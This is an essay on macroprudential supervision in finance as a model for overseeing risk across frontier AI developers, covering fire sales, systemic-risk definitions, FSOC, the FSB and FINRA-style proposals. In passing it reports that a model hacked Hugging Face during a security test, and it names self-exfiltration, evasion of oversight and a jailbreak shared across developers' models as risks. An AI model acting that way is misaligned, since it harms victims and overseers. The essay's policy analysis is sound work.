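# Macroprudential financial supervision as a model for overseeing AI risk across developers

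## Supervising firms and supervising the system

Macroprudential supervision is the oversight of a financial system as a whole. It aims to keep the system working, which includes dealing with risks that no single firm creates or can see. Microprudential supervision, which is older and narrower, aims to keep each firm sound. Until 2008, financial supervisors mostly looked at firms one at a time. Then much of the banking system got into trouble at once, and governments in the United States, Europe and elsewhere set up bodies to oversee the whole system.

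The idea has since been applied to artificial intelligence. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) argues that oversight of the most capable AI models has the same gap that bank oversight had before the 2008 crisis, because it deals with individual models and companies and has few tools for risks that build up across all of them. Judging that claim requires knowing what bank supervisors did before the crisis and why it fell short.

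### What a capital rule does

A bank gets most of its money from deposits and borrowing, and uses it to make loans or buy securities. The owners put in a smaller share, known as equity or capital. When loans go bad, the owners lose first, and depositors are at risk only once the capital is gone.

Governments insure deposits so that depositors have no reason to rush to withdraw their money at the first rumor. But insurance also encourages a bank's managers to gamble, since taxpayers cover the worst losses. Capital rules are the traditional answer, and *A Macroprudential Approach to Financial Regulation* (Hanson, Kashyap and Stein, 2011) explains the arithmetic behind them. Suppose a supervisor checks a bank once a quarter, and there is a 99.5 percent chance that the bank's assets will lose no more than 6 percent of their value between checks. Capital equal to 6 percent of assets then keeps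 the chance of failure in any quarter to one in 200.

*The Macroprudential Myth* (Kress and Zhang, 2024) points out that this calculation rests on two assumptions. The first is that trouble, such as a recession or a natural disaster, comes from outside the financial system. The second is that everything else, including what other banks do, stays constant while the bank responds. Anyone who accepts both would naturally believe that a system of sound banks is itself sound.

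### A fire sale

Suppose a bank has assets of 100, funded by 5 of equity and 95 of debt, mostly deposits. A rule requires equity to be at least 5 percent of assets. If the assets lose 1 in value, the owners bear the loss, so equity falls to 4 against assets of 99, a ratio of about 4 percent. The bank could restore the ratio by raising about 1 in new equity, or it could shrink. Equity of 4 can support assets of 80, so the bank could sell 19 of assets and use the proceeds to repay debt.

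A loss of 1 has led to a sale of 19 because of the rule itself. At a 5 percent ratio, each unit of equity supports 20 of assets, so losing one unit of equity means reducing assets by 20. The loss has already removed 1, which leaves 19 to sell.

Hanson and colleagues note that a microprudential supervisor has no reason to prefer raising new equity to selling assets, because either brings the bank's chance of failure back to where it was. When a bank is in serious trouble, however, much of the benefit of new equity goes to its creditors, whose claims become safer, so shareholders would rather sell assets than put in money. If only this bank is in trouble, selling is fine, because healthier banks buy the assets and take over the lending.

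Now suppose that every large bank holds the same securities and takes the same loss. Each needs to sell 19, but the banks that would normally buy are selling too, so the price drops. If it drops by 2 percent after the first round of sales, each bank's remaining 80 of assets loses 1.6, its equity falls from 4 to 2.4, and it must sell about 30 more to get back to 5 percent. The second sale is larger than the first, although the original shock is over. A 5 percent drop would have wiped out the remaining equity, even though every bank followed the rule and acted as a careful manager would.

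Economists call this kind of harm a second-round effect. It comes from firms' reactions to a shock and adds to the shock itself. *Vulnerable Banks* (Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar, 2011) models how losses lead banks to sell assets, which lowers prices and causes losses at other banks. The paper also shows how to estimate the size of this effect from balance-sheet data.

Banks can also shrink by lending less, which hurts companies that need credit. In 2008 banks did both. Kress and Zhang cite figures showing that new loans to large borrowers fell by 79 percent between mid-2007 and late 2008, though weaker demand for credit must account for some of the drop.

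Even banks that can foresee a fire sale don't hold more capital in advance, because much of the benefit would go to others. When one bank borrows more, it makes a future fire sale more likely, which would lower the value of the same securities on every other bank's books. Hanson and colleagues conclude that banks left to themselves will hold too little capital beforehand and shrink too much afterward. Their argument does not depend on deposit insurance, so removing the taxpayer's guarantee would not solve the problem.

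### What changes when the system is the object

In September 2000, Andrew Crockett, then head of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, contrasted the two approaches in a speech to bank supervisors. *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (Crockett 2000) summarizes the microprudential view as the belief that the financial system will be stable if every firm is sound. Crockett thought this standard could be both stricter than necessary and insufficient to keep the system stable. The occasional failure of a bank does the economy little harm, and supervisors who try to prevent every failure weaken market discipline. The steps each bank takes to keep itself sound can also hurt other banks, as in the fire sale.

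In *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?*, Borio (2003) compares the financial system to a portfolio of securities, with each security representing one institution. A microprudential supervisor is equally concerned about a large loss on any of them. A macroprudential supervisor first decides how large a loss the whole portfolio can tolerate, then works out how much each institution contributes to the potential loss. Two banks that look equally sound on their own may therefore face different requirements, because one is larger or because its losses are more likely to coincide with those of other institutions.

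None of this means stricter rules for every firm. Crockett pointed out that total capital in the system might be higher or lower than under the older approach, depending on the sizes of the banks and how much their exposures overlap.

### Build-up over time, and links at one moment

Macroprudential supervisors look for risk in two places. The first is the financial cycle. If the assets in the example gain 1 instead of losing it, equity rises to 6, which supports assets of 120, so the bank can buy 19 more. If all banks do so, prices rise again and their ratios improve further. Credit grows and lending standards slip, but the accounts show nothing wrong. Crockett observed that the usual indicators of risk tend to be lowest near the peak of a boom, when in hindsight the danger was greatest. On this view, risk builds up during good years and becomes visible only in bad ones. Supervisors should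 therefore make banks build up cushions in good times and let them draw on those cushions in a downturn.

Systemic risk also lies in the connections between firms at a single moment, which economists call the cross-sectional dimension. Some connections are direct. The insurance group AIG, for example, had sold contracts that obliged it to pay other financial firms if mortgage assets lost value. Kress and Zhang report that by early September 2008 it owed $10 billion to just six firms, including Goldman Sachs and Société Générale. Officials feared contagion, the spread of one firm's failure to others through such links, and arranged a rescue that eventually exceeded $182 billion. Because they intervened, nobody knows how many of the six would otherwise have failed.

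Firms can also fail together without owing each other anything. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank with large holdings of commercial real estate and a heavy dependence on short-term borrowing, went bankrupt on September 15, 2008. Creditors immediately pulled back from Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs. None of the three was among Lehman's thirty largest unsecured creditors, but lenders were frightened because these banks resembled Lehman. This is an example of correlated exposure, in which several firms depend on the same asset, supplier, method or assumption, so one shock can hit them all. A supervisor who examines one firm at a time can easily miss it, because the similarity appears only when firms are compared.

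### An old word and its new institutions

The word "macroprudential" was in use thirty years before it became well known. *The term “macroprudential”* (Clement, 2010) traces it through the BIS archives to a meeting on June 28 and 29, 1979, of bank supervisors who were worried about how fast banks were lending to developing countries. A Bank of England paper from that October gave the still useful example that each bank's growth may look sustainable when the growth of lending as a whole is not. A working party then used the word seven times in a report to central bank governors, and it appeared in an early draft of the governors' public statement of April 1980. The governors took it out because some felt it might suggest that supervisors had not been doing their job.

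The word "macroprudential" first appeared in a public document in 1986, in a report on financial innovation, and came into somewhat wider use after the Asian financial crisis of 1997. Crockett's speech defined it more precisely. In 2003 Borio wrote that "we are all (to some extent) macroprudentialists now". Daniel Tarullo, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, made the same remark in 2015 without the qualifier "to some extent".

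The word "macroprudential" became much more common with the global financial crisis. Clement's internet search found about 5,000 uses from 2000 to the end of 2007, and 123,000 from January 2008 to early 2010. Before the crisis, the policy debate was mostly about how risk builds up over time. Afterward, it centered on firms whose failure could bring down others. Kress and Zhang cite a count of about 50 jurisdictions that had formally adopted macroprudential measures by 2015, but they argue that the rules behind the label remain mostly microprudential.

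Five of the bodies that do this work recur in the discussion of AI.

- The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) is a US council of financial regulators, created in 2010, whose task, as the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* page describes it, is to identify and respond to threats to the country's financial stability.
- The Office of Financial Research (OFR) collects and standardizes data for FSOC, and Congress created it because senior policymakers had found during the crisis that they lacked basic information, as Brookings explains in *What is the Office of Financial Research?*
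- The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 group of large economies established in 2009, coordinates financial stability policy between countries, according to the Swiss National Bank's *Financial Stability Board* page.
- The European Systemic Risk Board has watched over the European Union's financial system since 2011, and it can issue warnings and recommendations but has no binding powers, as Spain's central bank notes in Banco de España's *European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB)*.
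- The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which dates from 2013, identifies risks to the whole British system and can act against them, while a sister authority supervises around 1,500 individual firms, as the Bank sets out in *Financial Policy Committee* and *Financial stability*.

### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, or OpenAI, which makes the GPT models. People might misuse such models, for instance to break into computer networks or to develop biological or chemical weapons. The models might also do dangerous things by themselves, such as copying themselves out of the developer's control or evading oversight.

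Developers manage these dangers through safety frameworks, published policies that specify which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The developer names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it, and tests whether its models have reached it. For example, the developer commits in advance to stronger protections for any model found to give real help to someone planning a cyberattack.

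This is close in form to a capital rule. Someone compares one bank's equity or one model's capabilities with a threshold, and the firm has to respond to the result. Mehta classes the frameworks, and the capability tests they rely on, as microprudential because both concern individual models or individual decisions to release one. The EU's AI Act has the same focus. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, run adversarial tests on them and report serious incidents, and these duties apply to the models that each provider puts on the market.

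Suppose several developers have each tested their own models and found that the safeguards hold. Someone then discovers a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, in one company's system. Mehta's concern is that the same technique may work on similarly built systems at other companies before any one company's internal review can catch up. The example is hypothetical, and Mehta's paper proposes a new system of oversight without data on how the existing frameworks have performed. But the example illustrates that a developer that tests only its own models cannot learn how far other companies share its weaknesses. The closest parallel in finance is the firms that resembled Lehman, because one discovery can affect all the AI developers even if they owe each other no money.

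The build-up of risk over time also has a parallel in AI. Each developer may judge its next model an acceptable step while the sector's capabilities rise faster than anyone's safeguards, much as each bank's lending looked sustainable in 1979.

In one respect, AI developers are less closely supervised than banks were even before 2008. A public authority sets a bank's capital ratio, but a developer writes its own framework and chooses its own thresholds. Existing law applies mainly once a model goes on the market. Mehta points out that models that developers build only for internal use, often their most capable, remain largely outside any formal regime.

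## What systemic risk means in finance and in AI

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models because those models carry "systemic risk". Bank supervisors use the term differently. The Act's duties apply to one model at a time, so they are not macroprudential oversight, although the shared term could suggest that they are.

### Two definitions

When governments set out in 2009 to supervise everything that could bring down the financial system, most G20 countries had no formal definition of systemic risk. G20 leaders asked the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, and the FSB for guidelines. The resulting report, IMF, BIS and FSB's *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), defines systemic risk as the risk of a disruption to financial services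 that is caused by an impairment of all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy, meaning the households and businesses that depend on finance.

An event must meet both conditions to count as systemic. If share prices collapse and people spend less because they feel poorer, the country may fall into recession, but the event is not systemic as long as financial services keep running normally. It becomes systemic if the collapse weakens banks so much that they cut back lending. A sharp rise in the cost of a financial service also counts as a disruption, even if the service remains available.

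An institution's systemic importance depends mainly on its size, whether others could take over its work, and how many ties it has to other institutions. It also depends on conditions at the time. Staff at the IMF, BIS and FSB observed that in a panic, trouble at a fairly unimportant firm can make people doubt the others, so they warned against dividing firms strictly into systemic and non-systemic.

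The AI Act, in point 65 of the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many users or because of actual or foreseeable harm to things such as public health, security or fundamental rights. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the developer through the companies that build products on the model. Lawmakers have since amended Article 3, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* page shows that they didn't change this point.

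The financial definition describes the state of a whole system, while the European definition describes the reach of a single model's capabilities. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities. Under the article that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, a model is classified as having systemic risk if technical tests show that it has such capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The European Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. An official applying these criteria therefore compares a model with the most advanced ones, but need not ask whether it shares a weakness with any other model.

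If only one company in the world trained advanced models, its best model would be the most advanced in existence. The law could therefore classify that model as having systemic risk, even though there would be no other developer for its failure to affect.

A dozen smaller companies could each have a model with the same flaw. Even if all the models were well behind the frontier and none had high-impact capabilities, an attacker who exploited the flaw in all twelve at once might still do damage that a bank supervisor would recognize as systemic. The 2009 guidance warns about such clusters in finance, where institutions are individually small but get into trouble at the same time because they have similar business models or hold similar assets.

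The European definition does include a form of spread. A flaw in one popular model reaches every product built on it and can cause trouble for all the companies selling those products at once. But this spread runs from a developer to its customers, and the classification involves no comparison across developers.

### Four things that the phrase can cover

People who worry about "systemic" AI risk may have any of four things in mind.

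- One developer causes a large harm. Its model does serious damage, and the other developers play no part in it.
- Aggregate risk is the total risk from all developers together, whether or not their failures are linked.
- A common shock is one event that hits several developers at once because they depend on the same supplier, method or assumption.
- Contagion is the spread of one developer's failure to another through a direct link between them.

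Common shocks and contagion are easy to confuse because both can leave several firms in trouble in the same week. It usually helps to ask whether the second firm would have failed if the first had not. Officials feared contagion from AIG because its failure to pay would have hurt its counterparties. Banks that all own the same falling securities face a common shock, and would be in difficulty even if they had never done business with each other.

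Contagion between AI developers would need some comparable link. Hypothetically, one company might use a rival's model to watch its own systems for intruders. If that model malfunctioned, intruders could get past the company's defenses. Such links are probably less important among AI developers than among banks, which lend to each other every day.

### Adding up the developers

Aggregate risk grows with the number of developers even when nothing links their failures. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of a serious failure in a given year. The chance that all five avoid one is 0.98 to the fifth power, or about 0.904, so the chance of at least one serious failure is about 9.6 percent.

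Suppose a regulator decides that society should accept a risk of at most 2 percent a year, and requires every developer to meet that standard. If all five comply, the public faces nearly five times the intended risk. If five more equally careful companies enter the business, the total rises to 18.3 percent, even though all ten comply. A limit on each developer does not limit the total risk, because the total grows with the number of developers.

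| Number of developers | Chance of at least one failure, each at 2% | Chance of at least one failure, each at 3% | Limit per developer that would keep the total at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 14.1% | 0.40% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 26.3% | 0.20% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 45.6% | 0.10% |

To control the total, as in the last column, the regulator would have to choose a tolerable total first and then divide it among the developers, much as Borio's macroprudential supervisor starts from the loss that the whole portfolio can bear. Each newcomer would shrink everyone else's share. Existing developers would presumably resent this and might use it as an argument for keeping newcomers out.

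These percentages are illustrative, since nobody knows the real chance of a serious failure at any developer. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. If they share a cause, the chance of at least one is lower, but several are more likely to happen together. The risk also accumulates over time. At 2 percent a year each, the original five developers have a 64 percent chance of at least one serious failure over ten years.

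Bank supervisors accept probabilities like these. The capital rule described earlier allowed each bank a one in 200 chance of failing in a quarter. If 100 banks each carry that risk independently, the chance that at least one fails in any quarter is 39 percent. As Crockett argued, an occasional failure of this kind does the economy little harm.

Whether it makes sense to tolerate occasional failures in AI, as society does with banks, depends on how bad one failure can be. If the worst likely outcome is a leak of customer records, society can absorb a failure now and then. If a single failure could help somebody release a dangerous pathogen, the main number to watch is the chance of at least one such failure across all developers. This is a reason to add up risk across developers even if they have nothing in common and their failures are unrelated, and it draws little on finance.

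### Three hard cases

*New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model hacked the technology firm Hugging Face during a security test. An incident like this, with one developer and one victim, is not systemic in the financial sense. If the damage is bad enough, it may still be a "serious incident" under the AI Act, a category that includes serious harm to property.

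The victim's role and the cause of the incident could also change that verdict. Some financial firms, such as those that settle payments, matter because everyone relies on them and has no immediate substitute. Similarly, if the damaged project maintains software that thousands of companies run, the harm may spread widely, though among the software's users rather than among AI developers. If the model misbehaved because of a training method that other developers also use, the incident is an early sign of a correlated exposure. The developer can probably find out by itself who depends on the victim, but it can learn how its competitors train their models only if they disclose it.

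A race between developers is harder to classify. Suppose every developer shortens its safety testing because the others are doing so, and each one's yearly chance of a serious failure rises from 2 to 3 percent. Aggregate risk, meaning the chance of at least one failure, then rises by almost half, from 9.6 to 14.1 percent, even though no model has failed and the models need not share a flaw. Calling this contagion would be misleading, because the developers pass on commercial pressure and no developer's failure causes another's.

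The race is closer to what economists call a negative externality, a cost that falls on others, which the 2009 guidance puts at the center of its definition. Banks impose such a cost when they hold too little capital before a fire sale. A developer that returned to full testing alone would lower the total only from 14.1 to 13.2 percent, and would bear the whole cost of releasing its model later. According to Fitzgerald, more than 1,300 technology employees signed an open letter warning that the world lacks the tools to deliberately pace progress across the frontier. The race can also lead to a common shock, because if every developer drops the same test, they may all miss the same flaw.

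In the third case, several developers' models already share a flaw that nobody has found. This is a correlated exposure, and the common shock comes when somebody discovers the flaw and uses it. Mehta's jailbreak, which works on several companies' models, is an example. It is unclear in this case whether the second model would have failed if the first had not, because an attacker might try the second only after succeeding with the first.

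The second model would have had the weakness all along, however, and no direct link would have carried the failure to it, so this would not be contagion in the usual sense. Cutting every commercial tie between the two companies would have made no difference. They would have needed to know that their models shared a flaw, and to fix it in both. EU law may classify each model as having systemic risk if all of them are at the frontier, but the classification would not reveal the shared flaw.

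### AI as a threat to the financial system

Financial authorities have issued many warnings about AI and systemic risk since late 2025, mostly about the possibility that AI might destabilize banks. Applying macroprudential supervision to AI is a different idea, in which AI developers take the place of banks as the institutions being supervised.

The most systematic of these documents comes from the scientific committee that advises the European Systemic Risk Board. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, trace systemic risk in finance to five sources:

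- liquidity mismatches, as when a bank owes money on demand but holds assets that it cannot sell quickly
- common exposures
- interconnectedness
- lack of substitutability
- leverage, which is the use of borrowed money

They then ask which features of AI could make each of these worse. They put the difficulty of monitoring AI systems first, followed by dependence on a small number of providers and the widespread use of similar models. Their analysis includes both common shocks and contagion, but only among financial firms. For example, banks that rely on similar models might all sell the same securities at once, which would be another way for a fire sale to start.

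Their main proposals include adjusting capital and liquidity requirements, strengthening the circuit breakers that halt trading in a panic, labeling financial products that use AI, and giving supervisors more staff and computing resources. One proposal would require AI providers to bear an appropriate share of the risk. The summary of proposals does not address whether or when a developer may release a model, which is understandable because financial supervisors have no authority over the main AI developers.

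Cecchetti and colleagues also say that existing rules, including the AI Act, focus on protecting individuals and shielding firms from legal liability, and so may not go far enough on systemic risk. The Act has its own definition of systemic risk, but the committee's criticism relies on the financial meaning.

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised similar concerns in Milan on November 16, 2026, in his speech *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026). According to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026), he warned that trading models could produce herd-like behavior and that self-learning algorithms could manipulate markets. AI agents acting for customers might also move deposits so quickly that a bank run overwhelms the usual safeguards. The Fed had just published a survey in which 87 percent of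 its contacts named AI as a salient risk to the financial system.

Some evidence weighs against the worry about herding. Cook (2026), in *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System*, described laboratory-style experiments by two Fed economists in which AI agents made more rational investment decisions than people did and were more inclined to rely on data than to follow the market. But EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports Barr's concern about traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data. Such traders might all sell at the same moment even if none of them was copying the others.

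Barr aimed his remedies at the use of agents in banking. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 (2026), in *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提*, lists explicit checks that a customer has consented to an action, technical limits on what agents can do, and constraints based on both rules and values. Neither this account nor Reuters's mentions a request about model releases. British authorities have also focused mostly on finance. Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the finance ministry, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority warned about the cyber capabilities of frontier models and advised companies to plan for the risks. In June the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden called for more advanced stress tests and suggested considering kill switches for AI agents in markets, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's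 *BoE*.

Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors in a letter published on August 31, 2026. Much of the letter deals with ordinary financial dangers, some of them made worse by enthusiasm for AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) notes Bailey's concern that AI companies and large cloud providers increasingly invest in each other, which could carry a shock from one market to another. Financial and AI systemic risk overlap here, because a financial link between developers is also a possible channel of contagion between them.

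Bailey considered cyberattacks the most immediate danger from frontier models. Banks depend on a few technology providers, so one successful attack on a provider could disrupt many banks. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that the letter urged financial institutions and their technology providers to prepare for simultaneous disruption at several firms, and to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", that is, on empty machines. A bank that could do this would be much safer, but the same model might still be dangerous to a hospital or a power company.

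Bailey also wrote in the letter that many jurisdictions have no protocols for managing the development, release and deployment of advanced models. He asked governments to support "safe and responsible model release and deployment on a global basis", which he thought should be a priority and would benefit every sector of the economy (Vasques, 2026, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*).

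This is the clearest case of a financial authority asking for action on model release. But a government could satisfy the request by checking each model separately before release, which would be microprudential oversight. Bailey applied system-wide thinking to the banks and their suppliers, and the reported passages contain no request to add up risks across AI developers. The Financial Stability Board's (2026) press release lists no specific measures for model release. In it, the board says it is looking at what it can do within its mandate and expertise.

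## A council of regulators for the whole system

Adding up the risks across AI developers first requires deciding who will do it. In the United States, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which brings together the heads of the existing financial regulators, has this job for financial firms. Congress created it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its main response to the 2008 financial crisis.

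### How FSOC works

Many agencies regulate American finance. Congress kept them all and created a council where they meet, supported by a small staff at the Treasury.

The Treasury secretary chairs the council, which has ten voting members. Eight of the others run federal agencies. Four of these agencies supervise banks or credit unions: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the National Credit Union Administration. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulate markets, the Federal Housing Finance Agency oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau protects consumers. The tenth member is an insurance expert whom the president appoints.

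Five more people have seats but no vote: the directors of the OFR and the Federal Insurance Office, and three state officials who regulate banking, insurance and securities. According to the minutes of the December 11, 2025 meeting (Financial Stability Oversight Council, 2025), the state officials came from North Dakota, Rhode Island and Maryland, and nobody attended as the insurance expert.

Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the council's ordinary decisions need a majority of the voting members then in office, which means six votes if every seat is full. Designating a company, which can bring it under Federal Reserve supervision, needs two-thirds, or seven votes if every seat is full. The Treasury secretary's vote must be one of them, so the secretary can block a designation alone.

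Every year the council must report to Congress and testify on emerging threats to financial stability, important changes in markets and regulation, and its recommendations. Staff from the member agencies write the report together, and the members vote on it. The members approved the 2025 edition unanimously.

The council cannot order the Federal Reserve or the SEC to change a rule. Under section 120 of the Dodd-Frank Act, it can recommend that a regulator apply new or stricter standards to a financial activity. The regulator must then adopt them, or similar ones that the council accepts, or explain in writing within 90 days why it will not. Christina Skinner, the Treasury official responsible for the council's work, said at the December meeting that this procedure is rarely used. The council mostly relies on recommendations in its annual report, which carry no such deadline. Skinner proposed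 a middle option, in which the council would vote on whether to send an agency a written request to deal with a risk.

The 2025 report illustrates the limits of such powers. Banks and mortgage companies depend on outside technology providers, and some financial regulators have more authority than others to examine those providers. The council found that the Federal Housing Finance Agency needed more of this authority, but it could only recommend that Congress pass a law.

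### FSOC's work on AI

At the same meeting Skinner presented a new working group on AI with three aims. The first two are to increase the use of AI, by helping the member agencies use it themselves and by looking for regulations that stop financial firms from using it responsibly. The third is to assess how investment in AI and its adoption affect financial stability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the members that "a short-sighted focus on safety at all costs" could hold the financial sector back, and encouraged them to remove rules that discourage experiments. The council planned discussions with industry for 2026 on uses of AI, risk management and regulatory obstacles.

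The third aim includes the possibility that investment in AI runs ahead of adoption, and the sector's dependence on credit, energy and supply chains. A separate group was to prepare for cyberattacks on financial firms and disruption at their critical service providers, following a joint tabletop exercise that the council had discussed in September.

All of this concerns AI's effects on the financial system, which is unsurprising because no member of FSOC is responsible for checking whether a developer's models are safe.

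The Treasury gained a role in testing models in 2026, although outside the council. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to models before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) adds that officials from the White House, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the standards institute NIST had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. They also had to decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The group somewhat resembles a council, but its task is to assess individual models.

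### The Financial Stability Board and its imitators

FSOC's members are subject to a single legislature, which can require them to answer a letter. The FSB's members have no common legislature. They include finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 countries and a few other places, along with the IMF, the BIS and the committees that write international standards for banks, insurers and securities markets. The FSB's charter creates no legal obligations, but members promise to implement the agreed standards at home and to let other members review whether they have.

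In a peer review, officials from several countries examine either one member's system or one topic across all members. They publish their findings and recommendations, and the government concerned decides what to do. A government that ignores the recommendations risks only embarrassment. The arrangement works, to the extent it does, because the officials who take part run authorities that can bind banks in their own countries.

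In 2023 Ian Bremmer, head of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a similar approach to governing AI, which they called "technoprudentialism". Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) defines it as identifying and mitigating systemic risks to global stability before they occur, without stifling innovation. The approach is explicitly modeled on the macroprudential role of the FSB, the BIS and the IMF.

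The companion paper, Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023), divides the work among three bodies. A scientific panel would assess the state of AI, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. An arms-control regime would have the United States, China and their largest technology companies monitor the spread of dangerous systems. The third body, a Geotechnology Stability Board modeled on the FSB, would pool expertise, assess systemic vulnerabilities and coordinate the response when AI causes a disruption, with support from national regulators and standard-setting bodies. It would also work closely with the big technology companies, which Eurasia Group thinks matter to geopolitical stability the way the largest banks matter to financial stability.

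Eurasia Group's proposal rightly borrows from finance the idea of a body that looks for vulnerabilities across countries and companies. But its goal of geopolitical stability is much vaguer than financial stability. A bank supervisor can say roughly what it means for payments and lending to keep working, while governments disagree about what geopolitical stability is, and some would prefer less of it. Eurasia Group also expected technoprudential bodies to operate independently of geopolitics, as it thought financial ones largely do. That seems optimistic because the two leading countries are competing over AI.

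In practice, the board would depend on national regulators, and in 2023 hardly any country had one for frontier AI. In August 2026 Bailey complained that many jurisdictions lacked protocols for releasing advanced models, which suggests that many members would still have little to coordinate.

### The brokers' regulator as a model

The American proposals of 2026 draw on a different part of financial regulation, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms under SEC supervision. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, calls such a body a supervised self-regulatory organization. Firms must belong to it, industry funds it, and a government agency can direct it or veto its actions. Congress has used the same form for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

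Mark Thomas, a lawyer, first proposed a Finra-like watchdog for AI in April 2026, and Google adopted the structure in a policy paper in June. On July 14 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published an essay proposing something similar. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan that Bessent had helped develop. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk praised the idea, and the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) says Senator Dave McCormick also supports it.

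The companies had reason at the time to want a regulator with written rules, which would at least be predictable. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both restrictions ended after informal negotiations.

| Proposal | Who supervises | Who pays | What the body checks |
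|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Hassabis | The federal government | AI companies | Models, up to 30 days before release, for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities |
| Plan linked to Bessent | The SEC | Industry | Undecided when the plan became public |
| Thomas | A new agency built from the Commerce Department's AI testing center | A levy on providers of computing power | Each developer's practices and models, including models for internal use |

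The terms in the first row come partly from *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, which the Council on Foreign Relations published that July. They add that developers would take part voluntarily at first, but would later have to pass the review to sell a model in the United States. *美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查*, 杨's account of the Bloomberg report for a Chinese financial news site, says that the finance and technology industries would both help write the standards under Bessent's plan. The SEC's exact role was still unclear.

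Thomas's design is the most detailed. The rules would apply to any company with a model trained using at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a threshold that only a handful of models on the market met. American developers would elect some of the board's governors, but there would be two or three more independent governors than elected ones. FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. The supervising agency could set the board a deadline for a rule on a given subject and write the rule itself if the board missed it. Examiners would audit a developer's work from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. A developer who disputed a finding could appeal to the board, then to the agency, then to a federal court.

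The usual worry is that examiners paid by an industry will favor it. Nguyen and colleagues compare the arrangement to credit ratings before 2008, when the issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them. They would let industry pay for shared testing tools but fund the work of defining "safe" entirely from other sources. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Steele (2026) draws on financial history to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. In September, a coalition organized by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked the Senate to have the government, rather than the companies, set binding standards.

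Defenders of the model mostly point to speed. *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article, argues that frontier AI moves too quickly for ordinary federal rulemaking, though it notes that the newspaper had earlier attacked bodies such as FINRA as opaque and unaccountable. Thomas adds that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year, more than Congress lets agencies pay.

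### Where the American plans stand in December 2026

The administration drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organization for frontier developers. Two people who had seen a draft described it to The Information, which reported in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* that the effort had stalled. In the meantime, the White House has used a voluntary accord and a task force.

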